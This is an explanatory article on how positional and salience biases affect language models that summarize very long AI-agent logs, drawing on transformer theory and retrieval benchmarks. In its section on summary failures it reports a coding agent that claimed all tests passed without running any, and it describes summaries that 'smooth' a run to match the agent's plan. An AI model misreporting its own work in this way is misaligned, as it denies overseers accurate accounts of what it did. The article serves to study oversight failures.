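# Positional and salience biases when language models summarize very long logs

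## What a summary of a long agent run has to do

Positional and salience biases are systematic tendencies of language models to use some parts of a text more than others, for reasons that have little to do with how much those parts matter. People use these models to condense reports, meetings and, increasingly, the records that AI systems leave of their own work. One of those records can be as long as two or three novels, and a summary leaves out nearly all of it. Even a modest bias can therefore determine whether the summary includes the one event that should change the reader's mind.

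### Agent runs and the models that read them

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that it can operate. Given a task, the model writes a request, for instance to open a file or run a command. A surrounding program carries out the request and returns the result, which the model reads before writing its next request. A tool call is one such request and its result. An agent run is one continuous attempt at a task, and the log is the full record of its steps (many papers call it a trajectory or a trace).

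The surrounding program, not the agent, records the tool calls as they happen. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares this record with two texts the agent writes: the plan it announces beforehand and the self-report, a closing message describing its own run. A summary may be that self-report, or a separate model may write it from the log afterwards. Either way, a language model has to reduce a very long record to a few paragraphs.

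Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word, while file paths and columns of figures break into more pieces. The model represents each token as a list of numbers and revises those numbers through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention scores each token against every earlier one, converts that token's scores into positive weights that add up to one, and mixes in information from the earlier tokens in proportion to those weights.

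The model then writes its summary one token at a time, and at each step it weights all the preceding tokens anew. Because the weights add up to one, the average weight falls as the text grows, to 1/300,000 in a log of 300,000 tokens. The actual weights are very uneven, as they must be for the model to be useful. But a fact deep in the log affects the summary only if its tokens get enough weight at some step, either directly or through later tokens whose representations already contain the fact.

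The context window is the most text, counted in tokens, that a model can take in at once. Google has offered models with windows of a million tokens since 2024, so a log of several hundred thousand tokens can go in whole. That solves the problem of fitting the log in. It does not follow that the model uses every part of it equally well. (An agent whose own history outgrows the window may carry on from a summary of that history, a step called compaction.)

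### How long the runs are

The usual measure of the length of agents' work comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Horizons have doubled at a roughly steady interval since 2019, and in May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

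A ten-hour horizon measures how hard a task is in hours of human work, not how long an agent runs unattended. METR explains that agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, in large part because they take fewer actions. The exact hours are also somewhat uncertain. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the human timings behind METR's trend and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but that counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. So hours of human work don't convert cleanly into tool calls, though tasks are plainly getting longer.

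Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted the tool calls in 5,851 sessions that real developers held with coding agents, and the median session had 59 actions. A run of 300 calls is about five times that, which is long for an ordinary developer session.

A long agent run is hard to summarize partly because of its length and partly because its steps depend on earlier ones. METR thinks of a long task as more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before. It does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many workers could split them up. In a log of such work, a step may look unremarkable until the reader compares it with another step a hundred calls earlier.

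### Who reads the log

Hardly anyone reads the log of a long agent run from end to end. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and one said of its intermediate work, "I don't care what it does in between." They talked most about checking the work afterwards, for which they used shortcuts. Some treated the agent's plan as a fair picture of what it had gone on to do, and some took passing tests as proof that the code was right. They also commonly skimmed the agent's outputs, its stated reasons and its summaries of changes.

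Others were stricter. One developer read and approved every line an agent wrote for serious software, though this was the finished code rather than the log. The interviews date from July and August 2025, 12 of the 17 participants worked at the researchers' own company, and most of the tasks were small, which Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect is why live monitoring seemed unnecessary. People might watch longer runs more closely, but they would also have far more to watch, and developers who skim short logs seem unlikely to study long ones.

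People who check an agent's steps can still miss its errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve participants, of an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, participants had the agent's full list of steps, with short summaries of groups of steps, and found it wordy and tiring to check. One task was to work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases the agent had failed to find the youth price and estimated one, and only three participants noticed.

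The second study replaced the list with condensed displays. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of the process and 65% of the time with a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. The two displays were used with different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had taken a reasonable approach.

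For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the individual steps. Participants who spotted an error did so faster than with the original display, but overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%. Those who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6. These figures are rough because the study had only twelve participants. Still, the researchers prepared the checklists by hand, with more care than an automatic summary would usually get, and the better presentation did little to improve judgement. The checklists also followed the agent's own account, so they showed a green tick wherever that account wrongly marked a requirement as met.

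### An invented example: the database migration

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer database to a new system. The agent makes 300 tool calls, each taking about 1,000 tokens with its result, so the log is about 300,000 tokens long. At call 12, the agent counts 500,000 customers in the old database. At call 140, it builds the new customer table with a join, which matches customer records to a list of sales regions and keeps only the records that have a match. Two percent of the customers have no region on file, so the new table omits 10,000 customers.

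No error message appears, because the command ran as written. The output is a plain line reporting that 490,000 rows were written. From then on, the agent checks its work against the table it made at call 140, and every check passes. The row counts agree, the formats are valid, and the sample queries return sensible answers. When the run ends, a language model condenses the log into 400 tokens, or about 300 words. A manager reads this summary and decides whether to erase the old database.

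Compressing 300,000 tokens to 400 is a ratio of 750 to 1, which leaves an average of one and a third tokens per tool call. If a sentence takes 25 tokens, the summary has room for 16 sentences, and at one call per sentence it must omit 284 of the 300 calls. A summarizer that picked its 16 calls at random would include call 140 about 5% of the time. Real self-reports are similarly compressed. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the reports made a median of four claims for those 59 actions and referred to only about one action in eleven.

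One sentence can cover many calls. "Inspected the old schema" might cover forty of them without leaving out anything of interest. "Copied the customer table" also covers call 140, but gives the reader no sign of it.

Most of the 284 omissions do no harm. The agent listed a directory, read a settings file, or mistyped a command and ran it again, and knowing all of this wouldn't change the manager's decision. A reasonable test of whether an omission matters is whether the reader would act differently on learning of the event. Omitting call 140 matters a great deal by this test, because a manager who knew about the join would keep the old database instead of erasing the only copy of 10,000 customers' records. Nothing else in the summary reveals the loss, since the later checks did pass. The join is the decisive error of the run, meaning the earliest unrepaired mistake that made it fail.

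The share of all events left out is therefore a poor measure of a summary. A summary that omitted 299 calls and reported the join would serve the manager better than one that accurately described 16 routine calls. Coverage, the share of important events that appear in the summary, is a more useful measure, but it is harder to calculate because somebody first has to decide which events are important. In this log, the decisive evidence is the figure 490,000, which takes up only a few tokens and is meaningful only when compared with the figure 500,000, about 128,000 tokens earlier.

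### How the summary can fail

A summary can fail the manager by leaving out something important. Both claims in "Migrated the customer table; all validation checks pass" are true, but the summary doesn't mention the lost rows.

A summary can also misstate what happened. "Migrated all 500,000 customers" is false, and this is a failure of faithfulness, meaning that the log doesn't support the summary's claim. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a real example when they checked agents' self-reports by hand. An agent reported that all tests passed, but in that session it had searched through the test files and never run a test.

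A summary can also mention an event without showing that it mattered, as in "Joined customers to regions and wrote 490,000 rows." This is accurate, and a checker looking for call 140 would find it, but a manager who does not remember the original count can't tell from it that anything important happened. Tests can easily miss this failure because a summary can pass for both coverage and faithfulness and still leave its reader to make the wrong decision.

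Several tendencies of language models make these failures more likely. One is position bias, a difference in how well a model uses content that depends only on where the content sits in the input. An advantage for material near the start is called primacy, and an advantage for material near the end is called recency. When a model uses both ends better than the middle, researchers say that content is lost in the middle. Call 140 is in that middle region, 47% of the way through the log. Position bias most obviously causes omissions, but it can also cause misstatements. A model that makes good use of the customer count at call 12 and the passing checks at the end, but poor use of what lies between, could easily write "500,000 customers migrated and verified".

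Salience bias is a preference for conspicuous or typical-looking content over content that matters more to the reader. Suppose the database connection fails at call 60 and prints forty lines of error text, and the agent tries again and succeeds. The failure has no effect on the outcome, but it is the most dramatic event in the log. Two sentences about it take up an eighth of the summary. The join may then be left out, or reduced to half a clause after the connection failure, with nothing to mark it as more serious. The summary may also favor a successful row count over a 2% shortfall, because migration reports usually include a row count but have no standard place for a shortfall.

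Smoothing means describing a run as more orderly, or closer to its plan, than the log shows. The agent's plan was to copy every customer and then verify the copy. Because verification did take place, the summary can wrongly report that the whole plan succeeded. Smoothing tends to produce misstatements, which are hard to catch for developers who use the plan as a guide to what the agent did, because the summary matches the plan.

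If a summary leaves out the join at call 140, a reader can't tell from the summary alone which of these tendencies was responsible, because the join is near the middle of the log, prints no warning and departs from the plan. Researchers can separate the causes by changing one property at a time, for example by moving the join to call 5, or by leaving it at call 140 and adding a prominent warning.

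## Why transformers give some positions more weight than others

In the invented database migration, the join that lost 10,000 customers is near the middle of the log. Several mechanisms reduce the influence of tokens in that region. Some come from how a transformer passes information between tokens and exist even in a model with random weights, while others arise in training. Researchers disagree about how much each mechanism contributes and what it implies for accuracy.

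### Causal masking favors the opening

A model that generates text from left to right uses causal masking, which lets each token attend only to itself and the tokens before it in every layer. The first token is therefore available to all the others, while the last is available only to itself.

With one layer, causal masking need not favor any position, because the final token can attend to every token and may weight them all evenly. The bias appears with the second layer. For example, suppose a two-layer model processes three tokens with even attention throughout. After the first layer, the second token's representation is half its own content and half the first token's, while the third token's is one third of each. In the second layer, the third token averages all three representations. The first token's content is in all of them, so it makes up 61% of the result, compared with 28% for the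 second token's and 11% for the third's.

In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a general version. They treat the mask as a network of one-way links from each token to all later ones, and add up the routes by which a token's content can reach the end, one link per layer. If attention is the only operation and the model's weights stay within bounds, the influence of every token except the first shrinks exponentially as the number of layers grows. The text affects how fast this happens, but not whether it happens. The softmax function, which converts scores into attention weights, never outputs an exact zero, so no route ever closes completely. Limiting each token's attention to a window of recent tokens slows this shrinkage but doesn't stop it.

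Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derived the exact size of the effect at initialization, when a model has random weights and no training. The attention scores carry no information at that stage, so on average each token attends evenly to everything it can reach. Let x be a token's position as a fraction of the input, with the opening near 0 and the end at 1, and let H be the number of layers. The influence of position x on the final token is then

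(ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

where ln is the natural logarithm and (H−1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to H−1. This is a density. The share of influence that belongs to a stretch of text is the area under the curve over that stretch, and the whole area is 1.

For one layer the formula gives 1 everywhere, so there is no bias. For two layers it gives ln(1/x). The second layer averages over every position y, and the representation at y is itself an average that gives each token up to y a weight of 1/y. Adding up 1/y for all the positions from x to the end gives ln(1/x). The area under this curve from the start to a point a is a(1 + ln 1/a), so the first third of the input has about 70% of the influence, the middle third 24% and the last third 6%. A third layer makes these shares roughly 90%, 9% and 1%.

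For a two-layer model reading the migration log, the formula gives a density of 3.2 for the customer count at call 12 and 0.76 for the join at call 140, about a quarter as much. With 24 layers, the density at call 140 falls below 10^−25, and such a model could not report the join or anything near it. Real models do use the middle and end of their inputs. The formula holds only for models without residual connections, and every standard transformer has them.

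### Residual connections and distance decay favor the end

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the representation it received instead of replacing it. The residual connection carries that earlier representation forward, so the final token's own content can reach the output without any averaging.

In Chowdhury's model, each layer keeps a share 1−α of the old representation and takes a share α from attention. After H layers, (1−α)^H of the final token's content has come straight through. Because all of that weight belongs to one token, the curve spikes sharply at the very end of the input. Other tokens reach the output by routes that pass through attention in some layers and skip it in others. Tokens in the middle lack the last token's direct path and have far fewer routes than the earliest tokens, so they get less weight than either end and the curve is U-shaped.

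The height of the spike depends heavily on α, so it matters how strongly actual models mix. With 24 layers, about 8% of all influence comes directly from the last token when α is 0.1. When α is 0.5, that share falls to 6 parts in 100 million, which is no advantage.

Position encodings, which give attention information about word order, can explain an advantage for the last few pages of a log, which a spike on one token doesn't. ALiBi, a simple position encoding, subtracts from each attention score a penalty proportional to the distance between the two tokens. RoPE (rotary position embedding), far more common in current models, takes the lists of numbers that attention compares and rotates each by an angle proportional to its token's position, so that the score depends on the distance between the tokens. Wu and colleagues showed that when a model relies on the slowly rotating components, RoPE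 makes attention weights fall with distance. The fall is gentle because those components turn by only about 1/10,000 of a radian per token.

Distance decay and causal masking have opposing effects. For a penalty of m per token and t layers, Wu and colleagues calculate that the most influential token lies about t/(e^m − 1) tokens from the end, or 228 tokens when m is 0.1 and there are 24 layers. Doubling the layers doubles the distance, while a larger m shortens it. This produces only a single peak, and a U-shape also requires the residual connections.

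Chowdhury argues that RoPE has nothing to do with the U-shape at initialization. Rotating a random direction leaves it random, so RoPE cannot favor any distance while the weights are random. In an untrained 24-layer network (the design of Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model), the influence curves with and without RoPE correlated at 0.99. This is compatible with the decay that Wu and colleagues derived, because they assume that the lists being compared already point in nearly the same direction, an alignment that comes from training. In a trained model, RoPE probably strengthens the recent end of the U-shape.

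### How well the theory fits trained models

The attention-only theorem implies that a deep enough model's output should depend almost entirely on the first token. Trained models don't behave that way, and Wu and colleagues left the mismatch as an open problem. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) offer a solution. For each layer of a trained model, they measure how much of the new representation comes from attention and how much from the residual connection. They then multiply the layers together to predict each token's influence on the output.

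The test covered ten models of 3 to 176 billion parameters and three collections of text, or 30 settings, with inputs of 256 tokens. To measure each position's actual influence, the researchers calculated how strongly a small change to its token would alter the probability of the predicted next token. They then scored each theoretical prediction by its distance from this measured profile, on a scale where 1 would mean moving all the influence from one end of the input to the other. The attention-only theory had an average distance of 0.62. The average was 0.60 with the common assumption that attention and the residual connection always contribute half each, and 0.09 with their measured contributions. In a smaller test at 2,048 tokens on one collection, the prediction using measured contributions was again the closest for every model.

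An intervention supports the theory more strongly than the fit does. Herasimchyk and colleagues weakened or strengthened every layer's attention output by 20% in six of the models, and used the theory to predict how influence would shift at each end of the input. The predicted direction was correct in all 24 comparisons, although four of the shifts were too small to distinguish from zero.

Chowdhury objects that a theory that uses measurements from trained models can't separate the effect of the design from the effect of training. The objection is fair for the RoPE models, where the theory's predictions also use average attention patterns from the trained network. It is weaker for the ALiBi models, because the predictions were still close when the researchers removed everything that depended on the text and kept only the mask, the distance penalty and the measured mixing.

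Neither theory implies that the U-shape is inevitable, although Chowdhury comes close to calling it that. In *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, Huan and Yuan (2026) conclude that causal masking can amplify early positions and residual connections can preserve an advantage at the end, but that neither alone forces a U-shape. Herasimchyk and colleagues construct a three-token example that meets their assumptions and gives the middle token 84% of the influence. A transformer's design makes a weak middle likely, and the learned weights can deepen or cancel it.

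### Attention sinks

The advantage from causal masking arises even when every layer spreads its attention evenly. Most trained models also favor the first token, which acts as an attention sink. Each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, side by side, and each head's weights must add up to one. When no token is relevant to a head, its weight still has to go somewhere, and the bulk of it goes to the first token, often a start marker with no meaning of its own. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, cite a measurement by Qiu and colleagues in which a model with 15 billion parameters put 46.7% of its attention on the first token on average, and 83% in one layer.

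*What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) points out that the first token suits the role of attention sink because the causal mask lets it attend only to itself, so its representation never mixes with those of other tokens. The model learns to turn this representation into a large, fixed signal within two layers, which makes it easy for attention heads to find. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces GPT-2's sink to three interacting components, and disrupting any of them weakens, removes or moves the sink. Other models lack one or another of these components and still form sinks, so no single circuit seems to produce them in all models.

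Transformers form attention sinks largely because of how they are trained. Rizwan and colleagues trained the same small transformer in two ways. It put 31.6% of its attention on the first token when trained to predict a token at every position, but only 4.9% when trained just on the answer to a final question, which it answered about equally well. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that sinks also largely disappear when training leaves out predictions made from short contexts. These results are evidence against Chowdhury's suggestion that causal masking is the origin of sinks. The untrained model in Chowdhury's analysis attends evenly, so it has no sink in any single layer.

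An attention sink draws weight to one token or a few, so it doesn't give early events an advantage. Call 12 of the migration log loses attention to the sink just as call 140 does. *FocuSFT* (2026) calls the combined effect of sinks and positional preferences "attention dilution" and finds that, after standard fine-tuning, only 13.5% of attention goes to the content of the context.

### What training demands of a model

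A model may also learn to favor certain positions because its training rewards this. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, tested this with two tasks from research on human memory. They trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 3.2 1B from random weights on lists of 64 nouns. In free recall, the model had to output the whole list in any order, so all positions mattered equally. In running span, it had to output only the last one to seven nouns.

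Training on free recall produced a primacy effect. Accuracy was nearly perfect across the list, so the effect showed mainly in the order of recall, as the models tended to begin with the first items. Training on running span produced a recency effect. When the two tasks were combined in training, the two GPT-2 models showed a U-shaped accuracy curve. Llama still recalled almost everything, but began its answers from either end of the list.

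Recency is expected in a task that rewards only the last few items. The primacy is more surprising, since free recall rewards every position equally. To look for its source, Salvatore and colleagues trained two other kinds of model on free recall. A recurrent network, which reads in order and keeps a running memory, also showed strong primacy. T5, a transformer whose encoder lets each token attend to both earlier and later tokens, had a flat recall curve. Processing a list strictly from left to right therefore seems to be part of the cause.

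Attention sinks seem to be involved too. When the researchers disrupted the attention layers with strong sinks, free recall suffered most at the first item and to some extent across the whole list, and the GPT-2 models trained on both tasks lost their U-shape. Running span hardly changed. Disrupting entire layers could damage more than the sink, but disrupting attention at other positions caused only local losses.

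Wu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about training data using much smaller networks, which had to retrieve a label from a list of eight pairs. A U-shape appeared when the network had a position encoding and the correct pair was always first or last in training, but not when the correct pair could be anywhere in the list.

These tasks are all artificial, so they show that a mixture of demands can produce the U-shape, but not whether ordinary training text contains the same mixture. That seems plausible, since the next word usually depends on the last few sentences and occasionally on something much earlier.

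### Whether the effect needs attention

Mamba is a language model architecture without attention. It reads tokens in order and overwrites part of a fixed-size internal state at each step. If the U-shape required attention, Mamba wouldn't have one.

Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, gave trained Mamba models of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters lists of 8 to 128 short statements, such as "Mike likes Sara", and then asked for one of the names. Accuracy was higher near the start and end of the list than in the middle. The models recall recent statements better because less of that content has been overwritten in their internal state. Recall of early statements depends on a small set of channels in that state that hold early content for a long time. When the researchers cut those channels off from the first statement, recall of that statement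 fell sharply. Doing the same to an equal number of random channels had little effect.

Position bias can therefore arise without attention, so attention sinks can't be the whole explanation. Like the usual transformer, Mamba processes text strictly left to right and is trained on ordinary text, and either could be responsible. T5's flat curve suggests that the processing order is responsible, although T5 differs from GPT-2 in other respects. Choosing a model without attention is not enough to get a summarizer without position bias.

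Airlangga and colleagues found a deeper dip in the middle when every statement used the same verb than when the verbs varied. Agent logs may resemble the repetitive lists because they are full of near-identical commands, but the study did not test logs or anything similar.

### From small and untrained models to large ones

Chowdhury compared an untrained Qwen2-0.5B with the trained version on 200 inputs of 2,048 tokens, measuring how strongly a small change to each token would alter the final token's representation. The most influential positions had about 100 times the influence of the least influential before training, and about 1,000 times afterwards. Training kept the U-shape but widened the advantage at the end to cover the last 10–15% of the input, and added sharp peaks at the boundaries between documents. A log has a boundary at every tool call, so its profile is probably much more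 jagged than a smooth U.

A thousandfold difference in sensitivity does not imply a thousandfold difference in the chance of recalling a fact. Chowdhury says explicitly that sensitivity does not measure retrieval accuracy, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection between the two to future work. In a trained model, attention also depends on content. If a user asks about the customer table, tokens that mention it can score highly wherever they are. If a user asks only for a summary, there is no specific topic to match, which may leave more room for positional preferences, but none of these experiments tested that. Some evidence suggests that these preferences hurt performance in practice. Chowdhury describes work by Hsieh and colleagues, who subtracted the purely positional part of attention and found that models then made better use of the middle of the input.

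Larger models seem to lose less accuracy to positional bias. The Llama model that Salvatore and colleagues trained was almost flawless on lists where GPT-2's accuracy clearly dipped. Yet Herasimchyk and colleagues found that the influence of tokens still varied with position in models of up to 176 billion parameters. These findings are compatible because a capable model may recall a token in an easy task even when that token has little influence. The uneven influence could still reduce accuracy on harder tasks.

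In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) calculated how much each position contributed to the next-word prediction at each layer of four trained models, the largest of them Llama-3-8B. The bias toward recent positions grew steadily with depth, while the bias toward the opening was slight and faded. This appears to contradict the idea that depth favors the opening, but much of the result follows from where they measured. By the last layer, a transformer predicts from the final token's representation alone, so anything useful from the opening has already moved there and counts as recent.

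The early layers are a better check. There, the last fifth of the positions had 30–40% of the importance, and in Llama-3 and GPT-Neo the first fifth had more than 25%. An even share would be 20%. Shuffling the words barely changed the profiles, which is good evidence that they reflect position rather than content. But the main test used windows of only ten words.

The biggest gap in this evidence is length. None of these influence measurements goes beyond 2,048 tokens, and the migration log is almost 150 times that long. The theory gives good reason to expect that models weight positions unevenly by default, with less weight on the middle. Direct tests are needed to measure how much accuracy a large current model loses there.

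### Architectural remedies

If sinks waste attention, one remedy is gated attention, in which a learned gate can shrink a head's output almost to zero. According to Rizwan and colleagues, the gate that Qiu and colleagues tested cut attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. On RULER, a benchmark of long-context tasks, the gated model scored 58.8 with inputs of 128,000 tokens, compared with 31.7 for the ungated model. Kimi K3, which has an advertised window of one million tokens, uses gates and also replaces attention in 69 of its 93 layers with a fixed-size running state, somewhat as Mamba does.

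Rizwan and colleagues wanted to know whether removing the sink also makes a model read its input evenly. They trained four small model designs, each with about a million parameters, to find a value planted in a short sequence. Adding a gate made no clear difference. The sink's share of attention fell from 31.6% to 26.1%, but ungated models that differed only in their random starting point ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%. The gates stayed mostly open, so the result is little evidence about gates in a large model with long training. The two designs based on Kimi K3 never learned the task, which the researchers attribute to their own simplified version of its layers.

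The ungated transformer's accuracy did depend on where the answer appeared, and the favored end of the input changed with input length. At 96 tokens, the length used in training, it was 10.9 points more accurate on answers in the first quarter of the input than in the last, though this gap varied widely between training runs. At 768 tokens, it was 15.2 points more accurate on answers in the last quarter. Rizwan and colleagues conclude that removing attention sinks and making accuracy even across positions are separate problems.

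That is plausible, but their evidence for it is thin. The ungated transformer found the right value only 26–35% of the time, when picking a value from the sequence at random would score 25%. Their two breakdowns for the gated model at 768 tokens are also inconsistent. Accuracy rises from about 22% in the first tenth of the input to 50% in the last tenth, yet it is almost equal in the first and last quarters. They published a testing plan for Kimi K3 itself but no results, so it is still unknown whether its design lets it read a million tokens evenly.

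Changing the training is another option. *FocuSFT* raised the share of attention on the context's content from 13.5% to 41.4%, though call 140 could still get less than its share. Chowdhury thinks that flattening RoPE's distance decay treats only a symptom, and proposes training aimed at the middle of the input, for instance by giving errors there extra weight. Chowdhury leaves testing this to future work.

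*What Makes Position Zero Special?* proposes ways to help models form sinks more effectively rather than remove them, on the view that transformers benefit from a consistent place to send attention. Rizwan and colleagues recount an earlier finding by Xiao and colleagues that a model's predictions get much worse when its stored context no longer includes the first few tokens. This finding and the recall losses that Salvatore and colleagues saw suggest that suppressing sinks in an already trained model could do more harm than good.

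## How position affects finding a known fact

The simplest direct test of position bias is to put the same fact at different places in a long input and ask the model a question that the fact answers. If nothing else changes, any difference in accuracy is due to the fact's position.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known version in *Lost in the Middle: How Language Models Use Long Contexts*. They gave each model 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 20 short Wikipedia passages. One passage contained the answer, and the other 19 were distractors, chosen because a search system ranked them the most relevant of the passages without the answer. The question came after the passages, and a response counted as correct if it included any accepted answer. The table gives accuracy for four models as the answer moved from the first passage to the last.

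| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% | 22.0 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 16.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% | 4.5 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 4.2 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo shows the U-shaped curve most clearly. It scored 88.3% when given only the passage containing the answer and 56.1% when answering from memory, with no passages. When the answer was in the tenth of 20 passages, it did slightly worse than it did from memory.

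GPT-3.5-Turbo was the extreme case. Claude-1.3 lost only about 4 points on the same questions, so the size of the effect varied a lot between models even in 2023. The smallest Llama 2 model did better only when the fact was at the end of the input, while the two larger ones did better when it was at either end. *HELMET* (2024) placed facts at different points in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best when the fact was near the end. On long inputs, they often did better when it was in the middle than at the start.

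### The same test on newer models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the design with eight models, from the small Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4. They again used 20 passages and the same five positions, with 500 questions in each of four languages. They summarized each model's bias as the gap between its best and worst positions:

gap = (highest accuracy at any position) − (lowest accuracy at any position)

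GPT-5.2 had a gap of 2.1 points in English, about a tenth of GPT-3.5-Turbo's. The eight models averaged 3.1 points in English, and the smallest model had the largest gap, at 6.8. The gaps were somewhat larger in other languages, and both DeepSeek models had gaps of just over 6 points in Arabic.

The gap doesn't show where a model is weak. It also can't be negative, so random variation pushes it up. In a set of 500 questions, 2.1 points is only about ten questions, so some of GPT-5.2's gap may be noise. But Li and colleagues still saw a U-shape in most of the models, which noise alone would be unlikely to produce so consistently. The middle is probably still the weakest place for many models, though by a much smaller margin.

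Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, had even flatter curves, but only two were tested, both from DeepSeek. The researchers looked at 65 questions that one of them, DeepSeek-V3.2, answered better with reasoning than without. In about two-thirds of these, reasoning had helped the model reconcile conflicting passages or pick out the relevant one.

The newer test was easier in one way, because its 19 other passages were random rather than chosen to resemble the answer. This probably doesn't explain most of the improvement, since Liu and colleagues also tried random passages and their models still did worse when the answer was in the middle. The bigger limitation is that twenty short passages come to only a few thousand tokens, roughly a hundredth of the migration log. The test also uses an explicit question with one answer.

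A model can have a small gap on one task and a large gap on another. In Chinese, GPT-5.2's gap was 2.7 points when the answer moved between passages, but 20.8 points on multiple-choice questions when the correct option moved between A and D.

### Long inputs with several similar items

Researchers call a fact hidden in a long text a needle. Strong models have found single, distinctive needles almost perfectly for some time, so newer tests hide several that look alike. In multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR), a long conversation contains several near-identical requests, each with its own reply. The model has to reproduce the reply to one of them, such as the third request for a poem about rain. Because the wording matches every candidate, the model must also keep track of their order.

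A similar difficulty occurs in agent logs. The line at call 140 with the 490,000-row count has many near-copies in the later checks, and a reader who wants the original has to distinguish it from them.

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* page reports that the model scored 98.5 on MRCR with inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 98.1 with inputs of 512,000 to a million. It lists scores of 66.3 and 55.5 for the previous model, Muse Spark 1.2, and 91.5 and 73.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The software developer Simon Willison reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% in the shorter range and 96.3% in the longer one, on a version of the test with eight similar items. Meta doesn't state how many similar items its version had, so comparisons between the two sets of scores are rough. Still, the best models can now do this almost perfectly on inputs as long as the migration log.

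These scores are averages over each length range, with no breakdown by position, but a very high average limits how large a position effect could be. If the items are spread evenly and every point Muse Spark 1.3 lost in the shorter range came from the middle third of the input, that third would still score 95.5. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 73.8 in the longer range allows for a much larger effect. If all its losses were in the middle third, accuracy there would be about 21, although there is no evidence in the published figures that the losses were so concentrated.

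*MGAL* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with more natural documents, does report results by position. It tested 12 models on United Nations reports of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, in six languages. Some tasks asked for a word or phrase, and others for a missing sentence or paragraph.

On questions answered by a single paragraph, GPT-5 scored 80.4% when that paragraph was near the beginning of the report, 78.9% when it was in the middle and 80.2% when it was near the end. GLM-4.5 had a clearer dip, scoring 72.1%, 64.4% and 66.9%. The averages across all 12 models were 74.9%, 72.5% and 73.5%, although Claude Sonnet 4 did best in the middle. *MGAL* uses different questions for different parts of a UN report, so lower scores in the middle could be due to harder questions rather than position bias.

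The sentence task is harder to interpret. Models had to choose which sentence belonged in a blank, and they averaged only 21%. The researchers report that most models did best in the middle, but warn against taking this as good comprehension, because sentences there tend to repeat names and facts from nearby sentences, which a model can match without understanding the text. The full results also don't clearly support a middle advantage. When scores are averaged over positions within the paragraph, only four of the 12 models did best in the middle of the document, and eight did best near the beginning.

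For the paragraph task, models had to write the missing text themselves, and scores were again lower in the middle. Scores measured word overlap with the original text and averaged only 15 out of 100. Because models did so badly on this task, the small difference between positions is weak evidence that position matters.

One experiment in *MGAL* is more directly relevant to setting up a summarizer. It moved the instructions for the sentence task, which normally came after the document, to the beginning or the middle. Accuracy rose for blanks near the instructions and fell for distant ones. An apparent bias toward one region of the text may therefore partly be a bias toward text near the instructions.

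### Loss from length and loss from position

A model can do worse on a long input without favoring any part of it. Length has an effect if average accuracy falls as the input grows, while position has an effect if accuracy differs between places in inputs of the same length. A test that hides the fact only in the middle can't separate the two effects, because it doesn't measure accuracy at other positions.

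In the 2023 experiment by Liu and colleagues, adding passages reduced the accuracy of the longer-context version of GPT-3.5-Turbo most when the answer was near the middle. Going from 10 to 30 passages lowered accuracy from 61.0% to 50.9% when the answer was near the middle, and from 76.9% to 73.4% when it came first. Accuracy barely changed when the answer came last (62.5% with 10 passages and 63.7% with 30).

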